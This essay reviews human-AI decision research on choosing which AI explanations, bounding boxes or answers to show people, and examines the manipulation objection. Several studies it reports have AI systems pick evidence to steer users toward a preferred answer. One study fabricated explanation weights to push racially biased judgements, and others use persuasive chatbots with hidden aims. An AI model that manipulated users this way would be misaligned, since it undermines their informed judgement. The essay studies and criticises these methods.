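If the AI can read 30 of 60 images, one person might delegate all 60, while another delegates only 15 of the readable ones and does the other 45 by hand. If the score treats delegation as the positive answer, as F-scores of this kind usually do, both people get 0.67. The first has perfect recall and 50% precision, and the second has 50% recall and perfect precision. But people in the experiment were right 84.4% of the time when they typed the answer themselves. At that rate, the second person and the AI would together get 88% of the images right, while the first person would get 50%.

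The F-score does not show this difference because it gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, though their effects on accuracy in this task were very different. Typing an image that the AI would certainly have read carried a 15.6% risk of a wrong answer, on average, which delegating would have avoided, whereas delegating an image that the AI could not read gave up an 84.4% chance of a right answer. An unchanged F-score therefore does not show whether over-reliance also stayed the same.

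In the table's example, the model predicted that the cue would raise the chance of a correct delegation decision from 39% to 61%. But if the person had an 84.4% chance of typing that image correctly, the chance of a correct final answer would rise only from 84.7% to 85.1%. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that Pred-RC does not consider the person's own ability, which Okamura and Yamada's earlier method does. Two participants said they used the AI when they were unsure of their own answer, which is sensible, but a delegation score can count it as a mistake.

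The target is also open to question. When the AI has an 85.4% chance of success, a person can reasonably believe that it does, but it doesn't follow that they should delegate such images 85.4% of the time. If delegating is right whenever the AI succeeds, someone who delegates at that rate will make the right choice on 75% of the images, while someone who always delegates will be right on 85.4%. Guo et al. distinguish between judging the AI's chances and applying a decision rule. Pred-RC's rule mixes the two, because it compares how often a person delegates with a probability that should instead be compared with what the person believes about the AI's chances.

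The rule can therefore withhold a useful cue. Suppose the AI's probability of success is again 85.4%, and a cue would raise the probability of delegating from 75% to 100%. The gap between the two probabilities would grow from 10.4 to 14.6 points, so Pred-RC would hide the cue. But showing it would raise the probability of a correct delegation decision from 68% to 85%. The problem matters less when people start far from the target, as the person in the table did.

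Pred-RC also needs a good estimate of the AI's chance of success. A designer who has one could drop the cues and have the system give the AI every task it is more likely than a person to get right. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, defend guiding people over deciding for them. They argue that guidance leaves people room to avoid the AI's failures and reduces the risk of an AI acting without their full agreement. The first benefit requires people to know something that the estimate leaves out, as drivers often will. For an automated car, the relevant chance is that it will get through the junction safely. The confidence scores of thirty detections do not provide that estimate, and the nine objects that the detector has missed have no scores.

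### Removing boxes while keeping reliance

Fukuchi and Yamada turned to bounding boxes in 2023. They presented the work at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence conference in June and had a paper on the same problem, *Selective Presentation of AI Object Detection Results While Maintaining Human Reliance* (2023), at the robotics conference IROS in October. In the scenario, a person watches an automated vehicle's object detections and decides whether to rely on the vehicle. The boxes serve as explanations, and some are removed because too many explanations can weaken their effect or even do harm.

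In an experiment, Fukuchi and Yamada found that their method could reduce the number of boxes "while keeping human reliance", though the abstract of the June paper gives no figures. If so, drivers do not need to see everything a detector has found to keep relying on the car, which is useful to know when designing a head-up display.

The stated aim is to keep reliance where it was, whereas Pred-RC is meant to bring it to the level that the AI's chance of success justifies, which may mean lowering it. Whether keeping reliance unchanged is desirable depends on whether drivers relied on the AI appropriately to begin with, and whether they still rely on it at the right junctions once the boxes are gone.

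An invented example shows how much the two aims can differ. A car has a 55% chance of handling a difficult junction, but 80% of drivers would let it carry on if they saw all thirty boxes. A designer has three possible displays of six boxes each, and a prediction of what drivers would do after seeing each one.

| Six boxes shown | Drivers who would let the car carry on | Distance from reliance with all boxes (80%) | Distance from the car's chance of coping (55%) |
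|---|---|---|---|
| Six clear, correct boxes | 82% | 2 points | 27 points |
| Six boxes at random | 70% | 10 points | 15 points |
| Three correct boxes and the three false alarms | 58% | 22 points | 3 points |

A rule that keeps reliance steady would select the six clear boxes. A rule that matches reliance to the car's chances of success would select the display with the false alarms, because false alarms show drivers that the detector is working poorly. If drivers cannot otherwise tell when the car will fail, they would not take over in about 37 failures per 100 such junctions with the six clear boxes, compared with about 26 with the false alarms.

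A plain warning would work better than a windscreen full of false alarms, but the example shows a risk in selecting boxes by their effect on reliance. The boxes that make drivers rely less on the car are often the ones that reveal a fault, such as a rectangle around an empty patch of road or a pylon labelled "pedestrian". A search for displays that keep reliance high will tend to remove these boxes first. Sometimes this only reduces clutter, but at other times it removes the driver's best evidence that the car is about to make a mistake.

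### Searching through the possible displays

Pred-RC has to compare only two displays, one with the cue and one without. When a system can show or hide each bounding box independently, n boxes give 2ⁿ possible displays, counting the empty one. Three boxes give 8, and the thirty boxes at the junction give 1,073,741,824.

A system can check every combination when the set is small. The later stock-trading system in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) chose among nine explanations, which makes 2⁹ = 512 combinations. If a reliance model needed a millisecond for each prediction, checking all 512 would take half a second, but checking every combination of thirty boxes would take more than twelve days. Fixing the number of boxes at six reduces this to 593,775 displays and about ten minutes of computing, which is still too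 slow for a car at a junction.

The simplest of several standard ways around this problem is to test each box on its own, which takes thirty predictions, and show the six that best serve the chosen aim. This ignores how boxes work together. For example, two boxes around the same group of pedestrians may give the driver little more information than one.

A greedy search tests only some of these combinations. It starts with an empty display, tries each of the 30 boxes and keeps the best. It then tries each of the other 29 alongside the first, keeps the best of those, and continues until it has six. This takes 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 + 25 = 165 predictions, or about a sixth of a second at the same speed.

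The search can still go wrong, because it never undoes a choice. Suppose a driver who sees no boxes would let the car carry on 50% of the time, and the display has room to box only two of three objects, a traffic light, a cyclist and a pedestrian. The table gives invented predictions for this example.

| Boxes shown | Predicted reliance |
|---|---|
| Traffic light | 60% |
| Cyclist | 55% |
| Pedestrian | 55% |
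| Traffic light and cyclist | 66% |
| Traffic light and pedestrian | 66% |
| Cyclist and pedestrian | 78% |
| All three | 80% |

The cyclist and the pedestrian are the best pair for staying close to the 80% that all three boxes produce, perhaps because seeing both reassures the driver that the car has detected everyone at risk. The greedy search picks the traffic light first and can then reach only 66% with a second box.

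Working backwards would find the right pair here. The search starts with all three boxes and removes the one that matters least, the traffic light. Going from 30 boxes to six this way takes 444 predictions. Another remedy is to finish a greedy search by swapping a visible box for a hidden one whenever the swap helps. With six visible boxes and 24 hidden ones, each round has 144 swaps to try.

When the aim is to maximize a quantity, greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible gain, provided that no box ever lowers the quantity and each box adds less when more boxes are already displayed. Reliance can violate both conditions. In the example, the pedestrian's box adds 5 points to an empty display but 23 points once the cyclist's box is there, and a false alarm can reduce reliance.

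As the car moves, the best six boxes may also change from one video frame to the next. Boxes that appear and vanish could easily distract the driver more than a full display would. The system could start each search from the boxes already on display and swap one only when the improvement is large, which would keep the picture steadier and reduce computing time.

A faster search cannot make up for a poor reliance model, and it may make the model's errors matter more, because the more displays the search considers, the more likely it is to find one whose reliance the model overestimates. Suppose showing all the boxes produces 85% reliance, and every six-box display produces 70%. If the model's predictions are typically off by 5 points, the highest prediction among 1,000 displays will be around 86% by chance. The search would then pick a display with predicted reliance close to the 85% target,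 although its actual reliance would be 15 points lower. Only testing the chosen displays on people would reveal the error.

The model also needs data on what people do with partial displays. Pred-RC's training set held about 9,000 decisions, from 151 people with 60 images each, and each image had only two possible displays. With thirty boxes, participants would have seen almost none of the displays in the search, so the model would have to generalise from the few they had seen.

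### Showing that reliance stayed appropriate

To test whether selective boxes keep reliance appropriate, a study must include junctions where the car would fail. It must count separately how often drivers let the car continue when it would cope and how often they take over when it would not. If a smaller display leaves both figures unchanged, it has removed nothing that matters to the drivers' decision. Total reliance alone would not reveal a shift from driver A's pattern to driver D's in the earlier table.

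Beating a full display shows that fewer boxes can be enough, but not that predicting reliance is a good way to choose them, because six random boxes, or the six with the highest confidence scores, might have done equally well. Pred-RC's random-cue group, despite its faults, addressed this question for confidence scores.

The claim that showing fewer boxes preserves reliance is also a claim that reliance does not differ between two displays, and small experiments can easily miss a difference. Suppose 50 drivers see all the boxes and 50 others see six, each driver makes one decision, and 70% of each group let the car carry on. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −18 to +18 points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial drop in reliance. Researchers can decide in advance how large a drop they would tolerate and recruit enough people to rule out a larger one.

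No one seems to have published a replication of the bounding-box experiment. Fukuchi and Yamada's next studies of selective explanation used stock trading, and their 2024 review of that work does not return to driving. Their closest related study of visual tasks is Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada's *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI*, which examined how different types of explanation affect trust in a visual search task, and then how adapting the explanations affects how well people identify what is in an image.

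## Choosing explanations that steer people toward the AI's answer

Pred-RC and the bounding-box method predict whether a person will rely on the AI. In their first stock-trading study, Fukuchi and Yamada tried to influence a more specific decision, how many shares a person buys or sells. Their method, X-Selector, shows the explanations it predicts will bring that number closest to the AI's answer. Because the task was simulated trading, the study tests the principle of selecting information for its predicted effect, but not its use in object detection.

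### How X-Selector works

Participants received three million virtual yen and traded one company's shares for 60 simulated days. Each day they studied a price chart and entered a provisional order. They then saw an AI's forecast with some explanations and entered a final order.

The forecast gave the probabilities of three outcomes over the next five business days: a rise of more than 2%, a fall of more than 2%, or something in between. For each outcome, the system had two supporting sentences and one saliency map, which colours the parts of the chart that counted most towards that outcome. With six sentences and three maps, the system could show any of 512 combinations, from no explanations to all nine.

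The researchers got the sentences by asking GPT-4V, a separate language model, to use the chart to justify each outcome. The system therefore had one argument for a rise and another for a fall, whatever the forecast. Neither argument described how the forecasting AI had reached its result.

A second AI turned the forecast into an order meant to maximise the trader's assets. This order was the answer that X-Selector steered people toward, and participants never saw it. The selection rule is

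x̂ = argminₓ | E[d_user | c, x] − E[d_AI | c] |

Here x is a combination of explanations, and c is everything else the system takes into account, such as the forecast and the person's provisional order. The person's final order is d_user, the AI's order is d_AI, and E is the expected (average) value. X-Selector predicts the person's final order under each combination and shows the one for which the predicted order is closest to the AI's.

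The predictions come from a neural network that the researchers trained on earlier participants. At first it predicted almost no change for anyone, so they had it predict separately whether people would revise their orders and by how much:

expected final order = provisional order + chance of a revision × expected size of the revision

If someone plans to buy 400 shares and has a 50% chance of reducing that by 200, their expected final order is 300. The predictions correlated at 0.43 with people's actual behaviour, so they accounted for about 18% of its variation.

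Comparing averages can hide how far individual people are from the AI's answer. If half the people who see a combination would buy nothing and the other half would buy 400 shares, their expected order is 200. If the AI's order is also 200, the gap under the rule is zero, even though each person is 200 shares away from the AI's order.

### Results with a strong and a weak AI

Before testing X-Selector, Fukuchi and Yamada ran a preliminary study, which 242 people completed. It used two periods from the same company's price history. The AI's forecast was right 75.0% of the time in one period and 33.3% in the other, no better than guessing among three outcomes. Some participants saw all nine explanations, some saw only those supporting the most likely outcome, some saw only the forecast, and some had no AI support.

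When the AI was strong, people who saw only support for its top prediction earned more than people who saw the full set of explanations, who did slightly worse than people who saw the forecast alone. When the AI was weak, people did best with the full set and second best with only support for the top prediction. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that the full set weakened the push toward the forecast, which was a drawback when the forecast was good, and offered several points of view, which helped when it was bad.

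In the main test, 39 new people used X-Selector with the strong AI and 35 with the weak one. With the strong AI, more people's orders followed the AI's hidden orders, and they generally earned more than the earlier groups, which saw either all the explanations or only those supporting the top prediction. Their earnings trailed the top-prediction group's until day 16, when the share price was falling steeply. X-Selector then showed explanations for "little change" alongside those for a fall, which may have persuaded more people to sell.

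With the weak AI, X-Selector did not bring people's orders closer to the AI's. People who saw the explanations it selected earned about as much as those who saw only explanations supporting the top prediction, and less than those who saw all the explanations.

These comparisons are fairly weak evidence. Fukuchi and Yamada report no significance tests, and the X-Selector users took part after the groups they are compared with. The paper's preliminary group sizes add up to 291, the number of people who passed a comprehension check, rather than the 242 who finished. Each accuracy level also corresponds to a single stretch of one share's history, so the direction of the market could explain some of the difference.

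### Stressing explanations instead of hiding them

A gentler way to steer people is to present every explanation but emphasize some of them. In *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) had a small robot read out explanations for all three outcomes and stress some by raising its voice, swinging its left arm and lighting up its eyes. Their method, DynEmph, chooses what to stress by predicting the effect on the listener. It measures how far each order the person might place is from the AI's order and averages these distances, so it would count the 200-share miss that X-Selector's rule leaves out.

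Participants started with one million yen and traded for 45 days.

| What determined the emphasis | People | Average final assets (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, weighted by the forecast | 88 | 1,015,200 |
| Steering toward orders based on the next day's actual price | 53 | 1,026,300 |
| Steering toward a trained AI's orders | 51 | 1,011,400 |

Steering seemed to help when the AI could not be wrong, with an advantage of 11,100 yen (standard error about 6,700), and to hurt slightly when it could, with a shortfall of 3,800 yen (standard error about 5,700). Results varied so much between people that chance could account for either difference. Someone who followed the trained AI's orders exactly would have earned 90,000 yen, about eight times what the people it steered gained.

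Fukuchi and Yamada later sorted the 51 people in the last row into four clusters by their daily trading:

- Sixteen "AI-aligned" people followed the hidden orders most closely and earned the most.
- Ten "cautious" people traded little and followed the orders only loosely, but had the second-highest earnings.
- Fourteen "delayed" people followed the orders more closely than the cautious ones, but lost money by reacting too slowly when the AI sharply cut its holdings.
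- Eleven "contrarian" people tended to do the opposite of what the AI's orders called for in the first half of the trial, and did worst.

The contrarians may have noticed the steering. When someone's holdings were far from the AI's order, DynEmph tended to emphasize the same point repeatedly. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that this made the robot seem intent on guiding people, who then turned against it when the guidance cost them money. They did not test this explanation.

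### The manipulation objection

Steering of this kind is open to an objection with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system chooses evidence for its effect on the user.
2. The user does not know what the system has left out.
3. Therefore, the user's agreement no longer shows that the user judged the evidence.

X-Selector's formula makes the first premise true by design, because it has no term for whether an explanation is accurate or important. For example, when the AI's order was a moderate purchase, X-Selector sometimes showed the saliency map for a rise without the sentences. It left them out because of the predicted size of the person's order, not because of any defect in the sentences.

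The second premise also holds for X-Selector, whose users did not see the explanations it left out or the order it was steering them toward. It holds less well for the robot, which read out every explanation.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found little sign that people can detect such selection by themselves. Their explanations gave each feature of a case a weight for or against a decision. A computer started from random weights and adjusted them until a model of human behaviour predicted that people would make the decision the researchers wanted. The weights still had to add up to support for the AI's recommendation. In one task, the researchers pushed people toward predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

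The altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair, on at least one measure, in three of four tasks. When Li and Yin used the same technique to promote better decisions, accuracy rose in three of the four. People did not rate the altered explanations as significantly less transparent, useful or trustworthy than standard ones in either case. Li and Yin's method is a more extreme case than X-Selector because it generates made-up weights, whereas X-Selector picks from a fixed set.

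People's agreement with an AI is evidence that it is right only if they would have been less likely to agree with a wrong answer. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, and users who see balanced evidence accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Their agreement raises the chance that the AI is right from 60% to 75%. If evidence selected to support the AI's answer leads users to accept 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, their agreement raises that chance only to 61%. A company that cited this agreement as a second check on the AI would be relying almost entirely on the AI's own answer.

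This conclusion holds even if users don't feel pressured. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing human-like AI, describes how people don't resist influence through framing and sequencing because they don't experience it as coercion, and may be entirely satisfied with a decision that is no longer really theirs.

Agreement can be poor evidence of judgement even without selection, since a person may accept an answer without looking at the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) notes that it is hard to test whether people have understood an explanation without prompting them to study it harder. All displays leave something out, but selection is most objectionable when the rule for leaving things out depends on the answer the system favours. A display threshold, by contrast, hides a low-scoring box whether it would reassure the driver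 or alarm them.

### The reply from freedom of choice

Fukuchi and Yamada base their defence on libertarian paternalism, the idea of influencing people toward better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. X-Selector's users could place any order they could afford. The researchers also hid the AI's order to give users more autonomy.

The low-accuracy result partly supports Fukuchi and Yamada's claim that guidance leaves people room to avoid the AI's failures. People did not move toward the weak AI's orders, and Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that they had assessed its reliability and decided for themselves whether to follow it. But the experiment did not measure people's reasons, and the same result would appear if the user model had predicted badly in that stretch of trading, leading to ineffective explanations.

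Their resistance did not improve their results either. How closely people followed the hidden orders had almost no correlation with their final assets (0.048). If those orders were little better than guesses, ignoring them would not by itself help or hurt. To do better, people also needed a better basis for their own decisions, and those who saw all nine explanations appear to have had one. X-Selector let its users reject the AI's answer but withheld some of the explanations they could have used to find a better one.

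Hiding the AI's order also arguably makes it harder to reject. A trader who reads "buy 300 shares" can ask why and refuse, but may not realise that the AI is recommending anything if shown only two sentences about a likely rise.

People who are steered may also have to make an effort to choose freely. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) discusses employees whose company enrols them in a default retirement plan. They can leave, but to regain their full choice they must spend time on paperwork they might otherwise have ignored. Similarly, the robot's listeners could give the unstressed explanations equal weight if they made the effort. X-Selector's users could not do this with omitted explanations, because they never saw them.

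Fukuchi and Yamada think the four clusters show that steering respected people's freedom, because people in different clusters behaved so differently. But the clustering method always returns the number of groups requested, which here was four. A comparison with people who weren't steered is more relevant. In the emphasis study's preliminary experiment, final assets varied more widely when the robot stressed nothing, and emphasis helped weak performers but also reduced the number of top performers. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the trained AI performed well throughout, so testing whether people can avoid following a bad one would require deliberately making it less reliable.

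### Matching the answer or matching the reliability

The low-accuracy result also follows from X-Selector's target. The formula includes the AI's order but not the chance that the order is good, so the method is designed to steer people just as strongly when the order is only a guess. An automated car's answer is its own plan, so the same target would favour boxes that make the driver accept the plan even when the car is about to fail. Pred-RC's target is the AI's chance of success, so it would steer people away from an AI that is likely to be wrong.

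Reliability could also enter X-Selector's formula. One simple way would be to aim somewhere between the person's provisional order and the AI's:

target = provisional order + w × (AI's order − provisional order)

The weight w could be 0 for an AI that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. A forecast that is right 75.0% of the time, when guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, then gets a weight of about 0.63. If the person plans to buy 100 shares and the AI's order is 500, the target is 350 with the strong forecast and stays at the person's planned 100 with the weak one. Fukuchi and Yamada also propose adjusting the strength of guidance to the AI's accuracy. That accuracy is hard to know in time, because they identified their strong and weak stretches with hindsight.

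Other researchers have moved further away from steering people toward the AI's answer. When Li and Yin altered explanations for users' benefit, they steered people toward a statistical combination of the AI's recommendation and an independent human judgement, which was generally more accurate than either alone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests giving people reasons why the AI might be wrong when their trust is high, and reasons supporting its answer when their trust is low. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing the explanations that add most to what people can already work out.

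*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to reduce human errors directly. It estimates how likely people are to err with and without the AI's support, and shows the support only where the estimated reduction in errors is positive and large enough to fit within a limit on how often support can appear. It does not need to count agreement with the AI as a success. These methods still choose information for its effect on people, so the objection's first premise still applies to them. But they do not always push people toward the AI's answer, so a user's agreement can still be informative.

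### Telling users about the selection

If the problem is that users do not know about the selection, an obvious remedy is to tell them. Recent experiments on persuasive chatbots suggest that the content of the notice matters a great deal.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when participants saw no notice about the chatbot. A prominent label identifying it as AI made practically no difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew it was AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

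In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed disclosure on 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw an interface that showed the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted 78% less toward the chatbot's aim than those of people without the interface.

Noticing influence without such help may protect people much less. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three shares, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and then ranked them again. For half of them, the AI framed the same evidence around their personal circumstances and values. Of that half, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. The people given tailored arguments noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced,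 but did not rate the AI as significantly more or less trustworthy, or its advice as more or less correct.

Rahman and colleagues recommend that an interface show which outcome it promotes, whose objective that outcome serves, and how the user's personal information changed the argument. For X-Selector, such a notice might read, "You are seeing two of nine explanations, chosen because they should move your order toward 300 shares." A general notice such as "Some explanations may be personalised" would be closer to the AI label that had no effect.

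A notice like the first one could also make people less likely to follow good advice. The chatbot experiments counted any reduction in influence as protection and did not test whether people resisted bad advice more than good advice. Halving the influence of a strong trading AI might cost people money.

Designers could instead give users some control over the selection. *Self++* (2026), a design proposal for augmented and virtual reality, would label every nudge as coming from the system and let people adjust its strength or turn it off. Another option is a button that opens all nine explanations. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, found that people with access to the underlying evidence could successfully evaluate the AI's output regardless of the type of explanation they saw. They could open that evidence on the same screen, which probably made them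 more willing to use it.

A driver approaching a junction has no time to read a notice or open a list. The display could show a small count, such as "6 of 30 objects shown", but the driver would have to learn the selection rule before setting off.

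## Experiments that withhold the AI's answer in some cases

X-Selector always showed users the AI's forecast and chose only which explanations to show with it. Other experiments tested systems that withhold the answer itself in some cases, which is closer to hiding a bounding box.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers the cases it is confident about and defers the rest to a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may refuse to classify. Their own system sorts photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when something moves nearby. The model gives each photograph a score m between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal, and defers when

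θ₁ ≤ m ≤ θ₂

This rule withholds answers with scores in the middle of the range, whereas a display threshold hides everything below one cutoff. It keeps answers with very low scores because they are a confident "no animal". The researchers set the two limits to make the combined system as accurate as possible while deferring about 1% of photographs. The model deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept, but its best guess was right on only 57.7% of those it deferred. The researchers estimated that people would spend at most three hours a month checking photographs, instead of 302.

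Designers have mostly tested such systems by simulation, combining the model's answers with answers that people gave earlier without any AI. This assumes that people judge a case the model defers to them exactly as they would judge it without any AI.

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption with 198 people recruited online. Each person judged 80 photographs that the AI had deferred, on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". For 20 photographs the display showed no information from the AI, for 20 it showed only that the AI had deferred, for 20 only the AI's prediction, and for 20 both. Participants were told in training that the AI sometimes deferred, but not that it had deferred on all 80. The researchers picked photographs so that the AI's prediction was right on exactly half.

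| People's accuracy | Not told that the AI deferred | Told that the AI deferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| AI's prediction shown | about 57% | about 59% |

(The bottom row is calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. The deferral message raised accuracy by 3.0 points across both rows, and showing the prediction lowered it by 2.4 points across both columns. Both effects were statistically significant.

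On the photographs that the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 points worse than with no message. On the photographs that the AI got right, the prediction improved accuracy by only 5.1 points. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to how many people's answers the prediction could change. People and the AI tended to fail on the same photographs, so when the AI was right, most people already agreed with it.

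The figures fit this explanation. With no message, people were right on about 66% of the photographs that the AI got right and 51% of those it got wrong. Seeing the prediction therefore corrected about 15% of their wrong answers and made about 17% of their right answers wrong. They seem to have followed good and bad predictions at nearly the same rate, but they had more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct.

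At those rates, showing the prediction would start to help once the AI was right on more than 63% of the deferred photographs. In the full test set it was right on 57.7%, which would reduce the harm from 1.8 points to about 0.7. The training may also have increased the harm. The AI was right on nine of the ten practice photographs, which gave participants reason to expect much better predictions than they were about to see.

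Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message helped because people took it as a sign that a photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not record how long people looked, so this explanation is a guess. They also doubt that the pattern would hold for other datasets or for people with more expertise. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same survey, and both did better with the deferral message, but the combined effects of the two messages were slightly different.

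A deferral message gives a person more information than a blank display. Someone who sees nothing cannot tell whether the AI was confident, unsure or switched off, while "AI model deferred" means that it was not confident. The message is also evidence about the photograph, because roughly seven in ten camera-trap photographs are empty but only 54% of the deferred ones were. Signal detection theory therefore implies that a person who learns of a deferral should lower the cutoff for reporting an animal. The message may also change who feels responsible, since it makes clear that the AI will not decide the case.

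An object display with hidden boxes usually gives people the blank version.

### Deriving a display policy from V(x)

Bondi and colleagues compared four displays, but far more are possible. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) offer a way to find the best display without testing each one. In their August 2026 revision, they apply it to fact-checking, where every statement is either true or false.

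The method starts from the AI's assessment x, the probability that a statement is true. The assessment must be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements with an x of 0.7 really are true. V(x) is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. For each statement the designer has three options: mark it true automatically, which is right with probability x; mark it false automatically, which is right with probability 1 − x; or show x to a person. The best achievable accuracy is

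W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

If x is 0.9, the AI alone is right 90% of the time, so asking a person makes sense only if V(0.9) is higher than 0.9. If x is 0.5, the AI alone does no better than chance, and almost any knowledge the person has will help.

The designer can also withhold detail by showing one number for a whole group of statements, which must be the group's average to stay calibrated. Whether this helps depends on the shape of V, people's accuracy when they see an assessment of x. In the fact-checking experiment, V was about 73% at an x of 0.24, 79% at 0.81 and 63% halfway between. With equal numbers of statements at 0.24 and 0.81, people would get 76% right if they saw each assessment, but about 63% if they saw only the average. Whenever V is convex (curves upward), showing the exact assessment is at least as good as showing an average.

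V could also bulge upward in places. This might happen if people stopped checking once the AI sounded sure, and then a vaguer display would do better. In general, the designer looks for the distribution G of displayed assessments that maximises

expected accuracy = ∫ W(x) dG(x)

where G can be any distribution that results from merging some of the AI's assessments and showing their averages. Agarwal and colleagues call V a "sufficient statistic" because the designer needs to know nothing else about people's beliefs, biases or effort. A designer can estimate it from data in which people always saw the assessment.

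### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues estimated V with 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Participants could search the web, received 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned after each statement whether it was true.

People were right on 73.5% of statements, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), though not on the same statements. When x was between 0.33 and 0.69, people did better than the AI, with a V(0.5) of 62%. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying the AI. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found themselves. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's underuse of the AI's assessment would add only 0.1.

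V was close to convex, so the best policy was to automate judgments of the statements outside the range and show people the exact assessment for the others. A second experiment tested this policy and four alternatives on 2,000 new people, who judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the assessment in the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
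| Automate confident cases, withhold the assessment in the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

For automated statements, the measured figures use the AI's expected accuracy, because no participant saw them.

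When people had to decide every case, showing them the AI's assessment added 3.5 points. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the uncertain ones added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The best policy gets nearly all of its advantage from automation. This makes sense because an assessment near 50% gives people little information.

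People still saw a percentage when the AI's answer was withheld. Under the second policy, they saw 57% for every statement, the average for the group passed to them. Under the last policy, they saw 65%, the share of true statements in the whole collection.

People contribute less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. But that policy would be 86.7% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone. This estimate uses the V measured in 2024 and involved no new participants.

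### When the display policy changes V

The calculation works only if V stays the same when the policy changes. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the displayed probability, not on the wording or the mix of cases behind the number. A display of 70% must have the same effect whether every statement in the group has a probability of 70% or half have 50% and half have 90%. People need not be rational for this to hold, since someone who always gives the AI half the weight it deserves still responds only to the number.

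The assumption fails when the cases that are easy for the AI are also easy for people. In the extreme case, a person can judge exactly the statements that the AI can. When the display shows 50% because the AI can't tell whether a statement is true, that person has to guess and is right half the time. But the person is always right if the display shows 50% because the designer merged statements the AI rated as certainly true with ones it rated as certainly false. In the experiment, people who weren't shown the assessment scored 68.9%, 1.6 points above the prediction, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for them.

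The assumption still predicted people's accuracy better than the one behind the usual simulations. Under the three-level policy, people saw an assessment of 24% for statements the AI rated likely false and 81% for those it rated likely true. They judged 73% and 78% of these correctly. V predicted 73% and 79%, while predictions based on the accuracy of people who judged the same kinds of statement without the assessment would have been 61% and 74%.

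Other experiments suggest that withholding some advice changes how people respond to the advice they do get. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had 1,096 people predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. People accepted an algorithm's advice 30.5% of the time when it followed every prediction, and 73.5% of the time when a trained policy showed it only where it was likely to help. Better timing doesn't fully explain the increase, because people also accepted 68.3% of the advice when it appeared in randomly chosen cases. On a score where 1 is perfect, people predicted best with the trained policy (0.781), followed by constant advice (0.770). They did slightly worse with random advice (0.755), so accepting more of it did not make up for the advice they missed.

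Whether withholding advice raises or lowers later reliance may depend on the person. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI's help. For some, the AI gave "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions, chosen at random. Everyone then got the same kind of advice on the last two. Among people who considered themselves financial experts, those who had twice received no advice accepted this final advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received advice. Among the other participants, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-described experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice, but this explained only a small part of the increase in their acceptance.

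If V had been independent of the policy, withholding some answers should not have changed how people used later advice. Agarwal and colleagues' test might have missed such a change, because eight statements per policy leave little time for habits to form. Their participants also saw calibrated percentages, while the other two experiments gave a recommendation or a risk score that people had to judge for themselves.

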